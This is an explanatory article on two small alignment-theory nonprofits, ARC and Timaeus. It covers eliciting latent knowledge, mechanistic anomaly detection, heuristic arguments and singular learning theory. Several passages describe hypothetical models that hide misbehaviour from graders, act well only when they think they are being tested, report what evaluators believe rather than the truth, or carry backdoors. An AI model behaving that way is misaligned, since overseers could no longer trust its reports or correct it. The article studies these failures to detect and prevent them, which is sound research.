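# The track records of small theory-focused AI alignment nonprofits: the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus

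## Two small organisations and what they set out to do

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, and Timaeus, founded in 2023, are small nonprofits that work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Their researchers look for a mathematical theory of why a neural network does what it does, whereas much alignment research trains a model to behave better and then tests whether it does. They hope people could use such a theory to judge when to trust an AI system in situations where nobody can test it. Both organisations changed a good deal in 2026, when ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, returned to run it and Timaeus's leaders helped to start a much larger nonprofit called Resolution.

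### Neural networks, and why tests are not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The largest language models have trillions of them. A network takes in numbers that may encode a picture or a passage of text, and outputs numbers that may encode a label or a guess at the next word. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, repeatedly multiplies the current list of numbers by a grid of weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

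Developers start with random weights and define a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave little probability to the word that came next. Developers then train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes which slight change to the weights would lower the loss on a batch of examples and makes that change. If w stands for all the weights, L(w) for the loss and η for a small step size, each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After this, they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

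The loss depends only on the training examples, and many settings of the weights can give the same outputs on those examples but different outputs elsewhere. Suppose a network is trained to spot tumours on medical scans, and most of the scans with tumours came from one hospital. The network may have learned to recognise tumours, or it may have learned to recognise images from that hospital's scanner. Its score would be the same in both cases until a second hospital started using it.

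Fresh test examples catch that sort of mistake, provided the tests resemble the situations that matter. This gets harder with more capable systems. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, considers a developer who penalises bad behaviour during training. The model might learn to avoid the behaviour, or it might still seek reward and get better at not getting caught, and the grader couldn't tell which had happened. A model with some long-term goal of its own would be worse, because it would have a reason to look well behaved in every evaluation, and further training could make it smarter without correcting the goal. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can notice a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

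Resolution distinguishes situations people control, such as training and chosen test environments, from those they cannot easily control, such as long real-world tasks. Nobody can safely run a full test of how an AI system would behave if it had a real chance to seize power. RESI, a nonprofit institute whose founders come from cryptography and other fields, makes the more general point that testing finds failures but cannot show that an important class of failure is absent.

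All this shows a gap in the evidence, but future models may still behave well in the cases the evidence does not cover. Christiano himself puts only a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC as a backup plan for that case.

### The two bets

ARC bets that people can explain a network well enough to predict its behaviour from its weights, and to do so more accurately than by running it with the same amount of computation. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. For a large model, there is almost no other method available. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of testing GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on a batch of simple maths problems. He can measure how often the model solves them but cannot derive the rate from how the model works, whereas a physicist who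 finds billiard balls bunching at one side of a table can usually work out why eventually. ARC plans to find an explanation of why a network does well on its training examples, use it to predict what the network will do elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better loss. If a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, a good explanation of its accuracy ought to include that condition, so that researchers can learn of it before it fails. The plan requires every such regularity to have an explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. It also requires that finding the explanation take not much more computation than the training that produced the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds.

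Timaeus bet that the geometry of a neural network's loss would reveal how the network's internal structure develops. Each possible setting of the weights can be treated as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground, so that training is a walk downhill. The map has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Many settings give the same behaviour, so the low points join up into valleys and sheets, with creases where they cross, rather than forming separate pits. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, connects the shape of the ground around a solution to how strongly an idealised learner favours that solution, and hence to when learning should switch from one solution to another. Timaeus's researchers wanted to measure this shape in working networks, infer from it what internal structure had formed and when, and eventually steer the process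 by changing the training data. At the start they hoped that important structures form in abrupt, detectable transitions, though they conceded that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were.

If sampling keeps outperforming ARC's methods, ARC's bet will have failed fairly visibly. Failure would be harder to recognise at Timaeus, because its measurements could be perfectly accurate and still not be useful for alignment. Even if both bets succeed, work will remain. Resolution, whose founders include leaders of Timaeus, concedes that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. Similarly, ARC's explanations could predict what a model will do, but someone would still have to decide which behaviours are bad.

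ARC rejects any algorithm if its researchers can imagine a plausible way it would eventually fail, so they can rule out most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that it may therefore miss methods that would work thanks to some helpful structure in real networks. Timaeus, by contrast, planned from the outset to run experiments alongside the mathematics.

### From 2021 to 2026

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he did foundational work there on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. On 27 April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on ARC, a new nonprofit working on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to try to do what people want.

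ARC then took on a second line of work. A team called ARC Evals tested what existing AI models could do, and in late 2023 it became an independent organisation named METR, while the theory work stayed at ARC. METR's *Paul Christiano*, a short page about its former adviser, confirms that METR began as a project of ARC and adds that he is no longer affiliated with METR. METR has become one of the best-known testers of AI models, but its achievements should not be credited to ARC, because the evaluations and theory teams did different work. The evaluations team ran models on tasks and measured the results. This produces valuable evidence, but the theory team wanted to get past the limits of that kind of evidence. Measuring how well a model writes software has no bearing on whether anyone can derive a model's behaviour from its weights.

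In April 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and conducting tests of frontier models, with a focus on capabilities that matter for national security. The institute's successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Christiano was technical lead and is now a technical adviser. He has still contributed to ARC's research, and ARC lists him as a collaborator on a recent theoretical post with Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Mike Winer and Victor Lecomte. But ARC worked for about two years without its founder in day-to-day charge, so most of the credit or blame for that period belongs to the people who stayed.

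On 22 October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced Timaeus as a remote-first organisation that would apply "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences" to alignment, starting with singular learning theory. The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who later gave up a tenured post to direct Timaeus's research.

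In June 2026 Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, all of Timaeus, launched a nonprofit called Sequent with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and members of that institute's alignment team. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution. *We're changing our name* explains that a startup in formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to check software) had launched as Sequent about a month earlier, and that a friend of the nonprofit's founders was behind it. Resolution's $160 million grant, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, puts it on a much larger scale than ARC or Timaeus.

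Little seems to remain of Timaeus as a separate organisation. It was still advertising research jobs in January 2026. Some months later, *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten included a job notice in which Resolution listed having "merged with Timaeus" among the achievements of its first couple of months. It is unclear whether Timaeus survives as a legal entity, but its head of research and two of the three people who announced Timaeus are now founders of Resolution. Timaeus's record as a small independent group therefore effectively ends in mid-2026. Resolution's later work will be poor evidence of what a small group can do, because its budget is far larger.

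Christiano returned to ARC as executive director at around the same time, in mid-2026. He planned to spend the next six months mainly on ARC's research agenda, while Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. The Alignment Research Center's *Full-time researchers* page now lists Christiano as both executive director and president, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, still introduced him as head of ARC on 16 November. He also works for the government one day a week. On 9 September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit because he sees a meaningful risk that people lose control of AI in the very near term and thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

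### What could count as a track record

The AI systems that this kind of theory is meant to make safe do not exist yet, so nobody can test whether it works. People can only judge it by indirect evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

One kind of evidence about a group's track record is whether other researchers take up the problems it poses. ARC set out its research agenda in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal information that it uses but does not report. More recently, it worked with AIcrowd, a company that hosts contests, on a public competition to improve its estimation methods. Outside work on a problem is decent evidence that the problem is clear and interesting, though people enter contests for other reasons too. It is weak evidence that a solution exists, and weaker still that the solution would make an AI system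 safer.

Theorems are firmer because a correct proof settles its statement permanently, given its assumptions. The problem is nearly always in those assumptions, since a result about an idealised learner or a network with random weights may not hold for a trained language model. Resolution's founders expect their proofs to concern "toy" versions of the real problem, so an experiment could always add some confidence. They also point out that AI models have begun to do serious mathematics, while it is still mainly people who judge which theorems are worth proving. If that is right, the number of theorems proved means less than it used to.

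Peer review helps with correctness and much less with relevance. The field is also small enough that reviewers will often know the people they review. The Alignment Journal is a new peer-reviewed outlet that publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Murfet is on its senior editorial board, and Christiano and Irving are among its advisers.

Predictions that could have failed deserve more weight than any of these. Christiano describes ARC's current programme as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks that, if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. If a method cannot beat sampling on a tiny network, that counts heavily against a plan to use it on a huge one, but success on the tiny network is only a first step. Predictions also deserve more weight if the researchers made them before seeing the result, because someone who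 already knows what a network has learned can often find a measurement that agrees.

The work of ARC and Timaeus has seen little use in practice. Resolution concedes that no existing nonprofit pursuing alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading companies. This is a substantial admission from people who had just spent years at Timaeus, though it also served their case for founding something bigger. ARC's work is meant for a time when other methods have failed, so a lack of users in 2026 is weak evidence about whether it will succeed. The lack of users is a fairer criticism of Timaeus, which hoped to produce tools for examining networks along the way. Even adoption would not show that either group's work had improved safety, since a company might take up a technique only because it makes training cheaper.

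That leaves the opinions of the few people who understand the work, most of whom are staff, former staff, collaborators or funders. Christiano is probably the best-informed judge of ARC. He runs it and is recruiting for it, yet he gives it only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. Since he has every reason to promote the project, such a modest estimate is more informative than praise would be, but it is still one person's guess about something nobody has done before.

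## A problem posed: eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published its first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It poses the problem of how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, the information that it uses but leaves out of its answers. The report does not solve this problem, but it explains how nine approaches could fail and invites other people to try.

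### The diamond in the vault

A hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so the AI chooses the actions. It uses a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The system runs many plans through the predictor. People, or a model trained on their ratings, then rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan whose footage looks best.

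Many of these plans will be too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief in and put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Both lead to the same footage and get the same rating. But the predictor could only get the second plan's footage right by working out, somewhere in its calculations, that the camera would be pointing at a picture, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Extra cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on the owner adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

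ARC wanted to ask the model instead. Developers would give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would then hope it also answers honestly in cases people can't judge.

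But two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude. As long as people label the training examples correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so the training data don't favor either one. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever enough to fool people, which is when the owner most needs the truth. If people sometimes mislabel the training examples, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes.

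Translation may also be hard in itself. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. A predictor might instead track what occupies each point in space, and a translator would then have to search those points for the diamond. Or the predictor might use concepts with no human counterpart. Christiano and colleagues call matching the two sets of concepts "ontology identification", and much of ARC's research at the time focused on it.

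### One round of the game

ARC's researchers worked on the problem by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a situation in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. The breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly, but doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. The builder can reply that the breaker's story makes no sense. Under ARC's worst-case standard, a single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. The method must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the unsafe model.

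One proposal in the report uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose the predictor follows events through time and produces the footage last. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has established that the thief took the diamond. A human simulator needs the footage, because a viewer might notice something later, such as a tear in the fake picture. So the builder proposes to penalise any reporter that relies on late parts of the predictor's calculation. He also penalises the reporter's own computation, so that it can't redo the predictor's work from the beginning.

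The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may or may not steal it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so. This reporter often finishes earlier than an honest one, so the penalty favours it, but it wrongly answers "safe" when the careful thief steals the diamond.

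The report's other proposals also fail, though not all as clearly. One would compare a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise inconsistencies. Christiano and colleagues thought a dishonest reporter could learn to pass such checks, but called their argument "very far from watertight". A game like this is quick, since a proposal can fail in an afternoon without anyone training a model. Its weakness is that both sides rely on imagined scenarios, and the people who come up with them also judge which side has won.

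Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. All three authors hoped to be much closer by the end of 2022 to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it was so difficult.

### The prize contest

ARC offered prizes for new proposals in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

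ARC gave prizes to proposals that got past every counterexample it had listed so far, but these proposals could still fail, and ARC published a further counterexample to each of the main prize-winning families. Sam Marks, for instance, suggested using continuity, by penalizing abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, until in the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The room hardly changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so a direct translator's answers hardly change either, but a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe" and would be penalized. ARC replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the predictor's internal state but could completely change the situation it describes,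 so an honest reporter would also have to change its answers abruptly.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that its researchers had not seen. But ARC concluded that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that the proposals converged more than it had expected. Perhaps the report had covered the obvious ideas well, and its long list of failed attempts may also have steered people towards variations on those attempts. The contest looks like a rather poor way to buy new ideas, but it did bring ARC into contact with capable people, including Jacob Hilton, one of the winners and now its vice-president of research.

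### Experiments on easier versions

Experimenters have had to study easier versions of the problem. To score a method for extracting knowledge, they need to know the right answer and have some reason to think the model knows it too. In ARC's hard case, people have neither. So none of the experiments meets the worst-case standard, though some come closer than others.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives a language model the same question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a small formula applied to the model's internal activations, turns each version into a probability that the statement is true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

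(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of one half to every statement. The probe is trained without labels saying which answers are true, so it cannot learn human mistakes from them.

Beliefs can be consistent and wrong. An owner who has been fooled will answer "yes" to "the diamond is safe" and "no" to its negation, so a probe that tracks the owner's beliefs passes the consistency test just as one that tracks the truth does. The method also has trouble in cases much easier than the worst case. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this criticism, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to an unstated assumption. After allowing for the difference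 in wording between "Yes" and "No", the method picks out whatever feature separates the pairs most strongly, and that feature may not be knowledge.

EleutherAI, a group that does open research on language models, took up ARC's problem as a project. Its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describes the problem as seeming to capture a core difficulty in alignment. To test solutions, Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and then checked whether a probe could still find the correct answer. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, reports that in these experiments probes in the middle layers often represented the knowledge independently of the model's final output. This is encouraging because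 it shows that a model can give a wrong answer while the right one remains readable inside it. But the researchers had planted a simple quirk and knew the right answers themselves, so the models had no knowledge beyond human reach.

More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) hid the knowledge differently in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, then recovered the word in two ways, by using only the model's inputs and outputs and by examining its internals. A secret word is much simpler than an alien theory of physics, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

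Censored Chinese models make a more natural test, because their developers trained them to conceal things for their own reasons. Here, too, outsiders can look up the facts the models conceal. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports honesty scores below 30% for three leading open-weight models. Two techniques that needed no access to the models' internals raised the scores notably. The experimenters also tried to detect false statements with probes and by asking a model to judge its own reply as though another model had written it.

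The probe experiments in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) come closer to ARC's worry about generalisation. The paper counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. It trains a probe on one kind of lie and also scores it on others, including one in which the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful intention. This tests whether the probe detects lying in general or only the lies it was trained on. The definition of a lie still requires a situation in which the model answers correctly and someone who can tell that it does. An AI that always said what people would believe would provide no honest answer for comparison.

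### What theory added in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned ARC's informal argument into a theorem. It gives the AI its own probabilistic model of the world and defines an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable under that model, given what the AI has observed. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that doesn't favor any of the AIs that perform optimally in training over the others may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that performs optimally simulates the evaluator.

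This addresses the worst case but leaves out the problem that worried ARC most, which is matching the AI's concepts to those of its developers. That problem never arises because Friedl and colleagues assume that both describe the world with the same variables. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the model and reward honest ways of computing an answer. ARC had already decided in 2021 that a solution would probably have to do this. The theorem strengthens ARC's reasons for that view but does not help anyone find such a method.

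ARC's old counterexamples can still help in examining new proposals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) borrows ARC's distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator, then proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, each labelled. When using the model, developers would ask for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. Some entrants to ARC's contest had suggested a similar extrapolation to better evaluators, and ARC had considered adding such labels. ARC objected that the label for a perfect evaluator never occurs in training, so a model that had learned how its training data came about might treat that label as an accident, or do something else unwanted. This doesn't show that the 2026 method fails on today's models, but it is a reason to check how they respond to a label they never saw in training.

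### From asking questions to checking reasons

During 2022 ARC largely gave up on training a better reporter. The report's most promising remaining idea was to examine why a reporter's answers fit together, and by the time ARC published *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, its researchers were working almost entirely on that idea. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an output that looks normal but came from a different internal mechanism than usual.

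In the vault example, developers would collect cases in which they are confident nobody tampered with anything, and find out why the predictor keeps predicting a diamond on camera. The explanation might be that diamonds are stable arrangements of atoms and that the camera picks up the light they reflect. For a new plan, the developers would check whether the same explanation accounts for the predicted diamond. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. This method doesn't require asking the model questions, so it avoids the risk that the answers are only what the developers want to hear.

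More formally, let f(x) measure some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the task is to work out how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain variation among the trusted cases. Standard anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, but here the alarm should depend on whether the model handles the input in a new way, however ordinary or strange the input is.

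ARC sketched a test for the simplest situation, in which the diamond can appear for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Developers may not know which of these reasons involve tampering. But if they chose the trusted cases well, they may be confident that tampering accounts for no more than a small fraction ε of the total probability. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the total could then be the complete set of innocent ones. The test flags a new case if even one such set fails to account for it. If ε is small enough, this catches tampering but also raises some false alarms.

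The idea might also expose a model that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave, since its behaviour would have a different cause once that chance came. It also gave experimenters something to work on, because ARC thought that existing models pose hard problems of anomaly detection but no hard instances of its original problem. ARC suggested starting with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model, and trying to recognise when a trigger has caused an output.

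The serious difficulty was false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and then a thief turns up and the AI stops him with an ingenious defence, the diamond is on camera for a new reason. The test may flag that defence just as it would flag a rigged camera. ARC's tentative answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate, and look for the earliest cause they share. A real diamond affects both sensors however the AI protected it, whereas a thief has to fake each one. But ARC mostly set this aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is, which it sought in heuristic arguments, its theory of reasoned but unproved estimates.

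ARC was still presenting the plan in July 2023, when Mark Xu discussed it at length in a podcast interview with Filan (2023). Three years later, ARC researcher Michael Winer described mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of ARC's plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Winer thinks MAD would solve both deception and the gaming of rewards if it worked, but he writes that "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work" and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models perform well.

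Winer was speaking for himself, but Christiano's account from the same year is similar. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define a loss in terms of what causes their observations, but he says ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle. In reply to a comment, he said that ARC's methods might estimate the chance that an investigation would find something terrible, but that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could reveal. Such a takeover is analogous to the vault with a perfect fake in it, so ARC has put off the hardest part of its original problem until the rest of its programme works.

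### What an unsolved problem is worth

ARC's report contributed a good problem, which can be valuable, particularly in a young field where people may not notice that they are all making the same mistake. Anyone who expects a model trained to answer easy questions truthfully to do the same with hard ones now has to explain why it would not learn to say what people believe instead. Before 2021, somebody might reasonably have hoped for truthful answers to hard questions without explaining this, and the hope may yet prove correct in practice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which bases a safety argument on an honest AI, addresses ARC's problem as an objection to that argument. Its proposed system must put its hidden assumptions into plain language so that people can question it about them. The paper concedes that this does not fully resolve the problem, but argues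 that its guarantees don't need a full solution.

The problem is less well posed than it looks. Christiano and colleagues had no definition of knowledge and relied on examples so clear that nobody would dispute them. Such examples can show that a method fails but can't prove that it works. Friedl and colleagues did supply definitions, but they assumed away the mismatch of concepts. Mechanistic anomaly detection is even less well defined, since according to Winer nobody can yet say mathematically what success would mean.

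ARC also shouldn't get full credit for the experiments that cite it. Developers have many other reasons to want to know when a language model is lying, and much of this work would probably have happened anyway under another name. The report was also hard to turn into experiments. A visitor who spent two weeks at ARC wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that they had previously known its approach only through this problem, and had struggled to translate it into experiments on existing models.

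The result is disappointing compared with ARC's hopes for the end of 2022, but not shocking, since Christiano had put the chance of major progress within a year at only one in four. ARC did gain a firmer view of where the difficulty lies, which is in explaining why a model behaves as it does. The report has clearly improved how researchers reason about honesty in AI systems. But after five years, ARC has no method for making a system honest. Its change of direction will have been worthwhile only if explanations turn out to be easier to find than honest reporters were.

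## ARC's theory of heuristic arguments

To check whether a model was behaving well for the usual reasons, ARC first needed an account of what counts as a reason. Mathematicians had part of one, because they often have good grounds for believing a statement long before anyone proves it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to turn one common kind of unproved argument into an algorithm, which ARC hoped to use on neural networks.

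### Counting twin primes without a proof

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone wants to know how many pairs there are below a million. By the prime number theorem, a random number between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, that is 1/13.8, or about 7%. Calculating how often x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard. But if the two events were independent, both would happen with probability 1/(ln N)², and there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs, or 5,239 below a million.

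Christiano and colleagues call this step the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the average of X and the average of Y, but nothing about how they are related, should guess that the average of XY is the product of the two averages. They should revise that guess if someone points out a relationship.

For twin primes, knowing that x is prime changes the chance that x + 2 is prime in several ways. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x + 2 is also more likely than usual to be a multiple of 3, because x isn't one, and this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning for 5 multiplies it by 15/16, and larger primes have progressively smaller effects. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 6,917. Small numbers are also prime more often than numbers near a million, and allowing for that raises the estimate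 to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

The method appealed to ARC because it gives an estimate without counting any twin primes. But it can go badly wrong. For pairs x and x + 1, the first estimate is again 5,239, yet one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The simple estimate can also be off by chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 it is about one twin pair and there are actually four, but the estimate's own probabilities allow for that much variation. They don't account for the possibility that someone will later notice a fact the estimate ignored, such as that one of the two numbers must be even. A heuristic argument can therefore give probability 1 to a false statement, such as that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime.

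Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously, since they judged themselves whether the arguments were convincing.

### What a general estimator would have to do

A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it. ARC wanted a program that could do something similar for arguments that fall short of proof, and called this program a heuristic estimator. The estimator takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess of the quantity's value. It doesn't generate the arguments itself. It gives an estimate even with no arguments, and revises the estimate as arguments are added.

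*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of estimating the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone computes them, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it averages 4.5 and the estimated sum is 90. If someone then proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. Proving that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

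Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. In 2022, ARC wanted G to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is the constant: G(c | Π) = c.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- Proofs count. If someone can prove that Y is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments Π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
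- Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- If nothing in Π gives a reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

The conditions about irrelevance and independence were informal, but even the precise ones are easy to violate. Consider an estimator that takes the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives ½ for each, and its estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0, so their actual sum is 1.

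In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They didn't require every new argument to improve the estimate, because they thought valid arguments could sometimes make it worse.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis, combines two of the properties in a restricted setting. It gives an algorithm for estimating how often a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates, outputs 1. The algorithm's estimates add up and respect proofs because it lists all the constraints these two properties impose and then finds numbers that satisfy them. But uninformative arguments can change its estimates, so an estimator can have both properties and still be unreasonable.

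### The search for a stricter requirement

Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Christiano and colleagues tried in 2024 to build this idea into the estimator. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, they wanted

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the digits, an estimator given only the proof about √101 should expect its estimate after the next proof to be 90.5, the same as its current one. This rule is similar to the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. A related condition requires that, by the estimator's own estimate, its errors are uncorrelated with estimates it could already have made.

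These conditions did not help much in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy the equation by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, without giving sensible estimates of anything else. It is also hard to design a program from a rule about how it estimates its own estimates.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition that they could check from outside. Fix a distribution D of problems and some easily calculated predictor X. An estimator f is "accurate" with respect to X if

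E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where E is the average over problems Y drawn from D. If this fails, adding some multiple of X to the estimate would improve it.

They tested the idea on the permanent of a matrix. Calculating a permanent means choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them together, and adding up the products for every possible choice. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. The number of choices grows very quickly with the size of the matrix, so an estimate is useful. Different presumptions of independence lead to different estimates: 10.5 from the row totals, 12 from the column totals and 12.5 from the total of all the entries. A natural way to combine them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the overall one, which gives 10.08. This is close to the true value, but this way of combining estimates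 isn't accurate in the sense above. Linear regression gives an accurate combination, but it produces negative estimates for some matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. Christiano and colleagues found no natural estimator that avoids both problems.

Their other test was to estimate the average product of many correlated, normally distributed variables. They proved that merging two partial estimates into an accurate linear one is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. Computer scientists don't expect any fast algorithm for problems this hard. An approximate merge is feasible unless the partial estimates are nearly redundant.

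They concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement, partly because the choice of D was arbitrary, and had no replacement they were satisfied with. This work is useful because it rules out some natural ideas. But two years after ARC proposed the heuristic estimator, nobody knew how to build a reasonable one, or even precisely what would make one reasonable.

### Scoring an explanation

An estimator also depends on the quality of its arguments. If Y is a sum of many terms, an argument that calculates only the positive ones may make the estimate far too high. ARC's Jacob Hilton proposed surprise accounting in 2024 as a way to score explanations. The score is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once someone accepts the explanation, and a lower score is better. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one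 bit.

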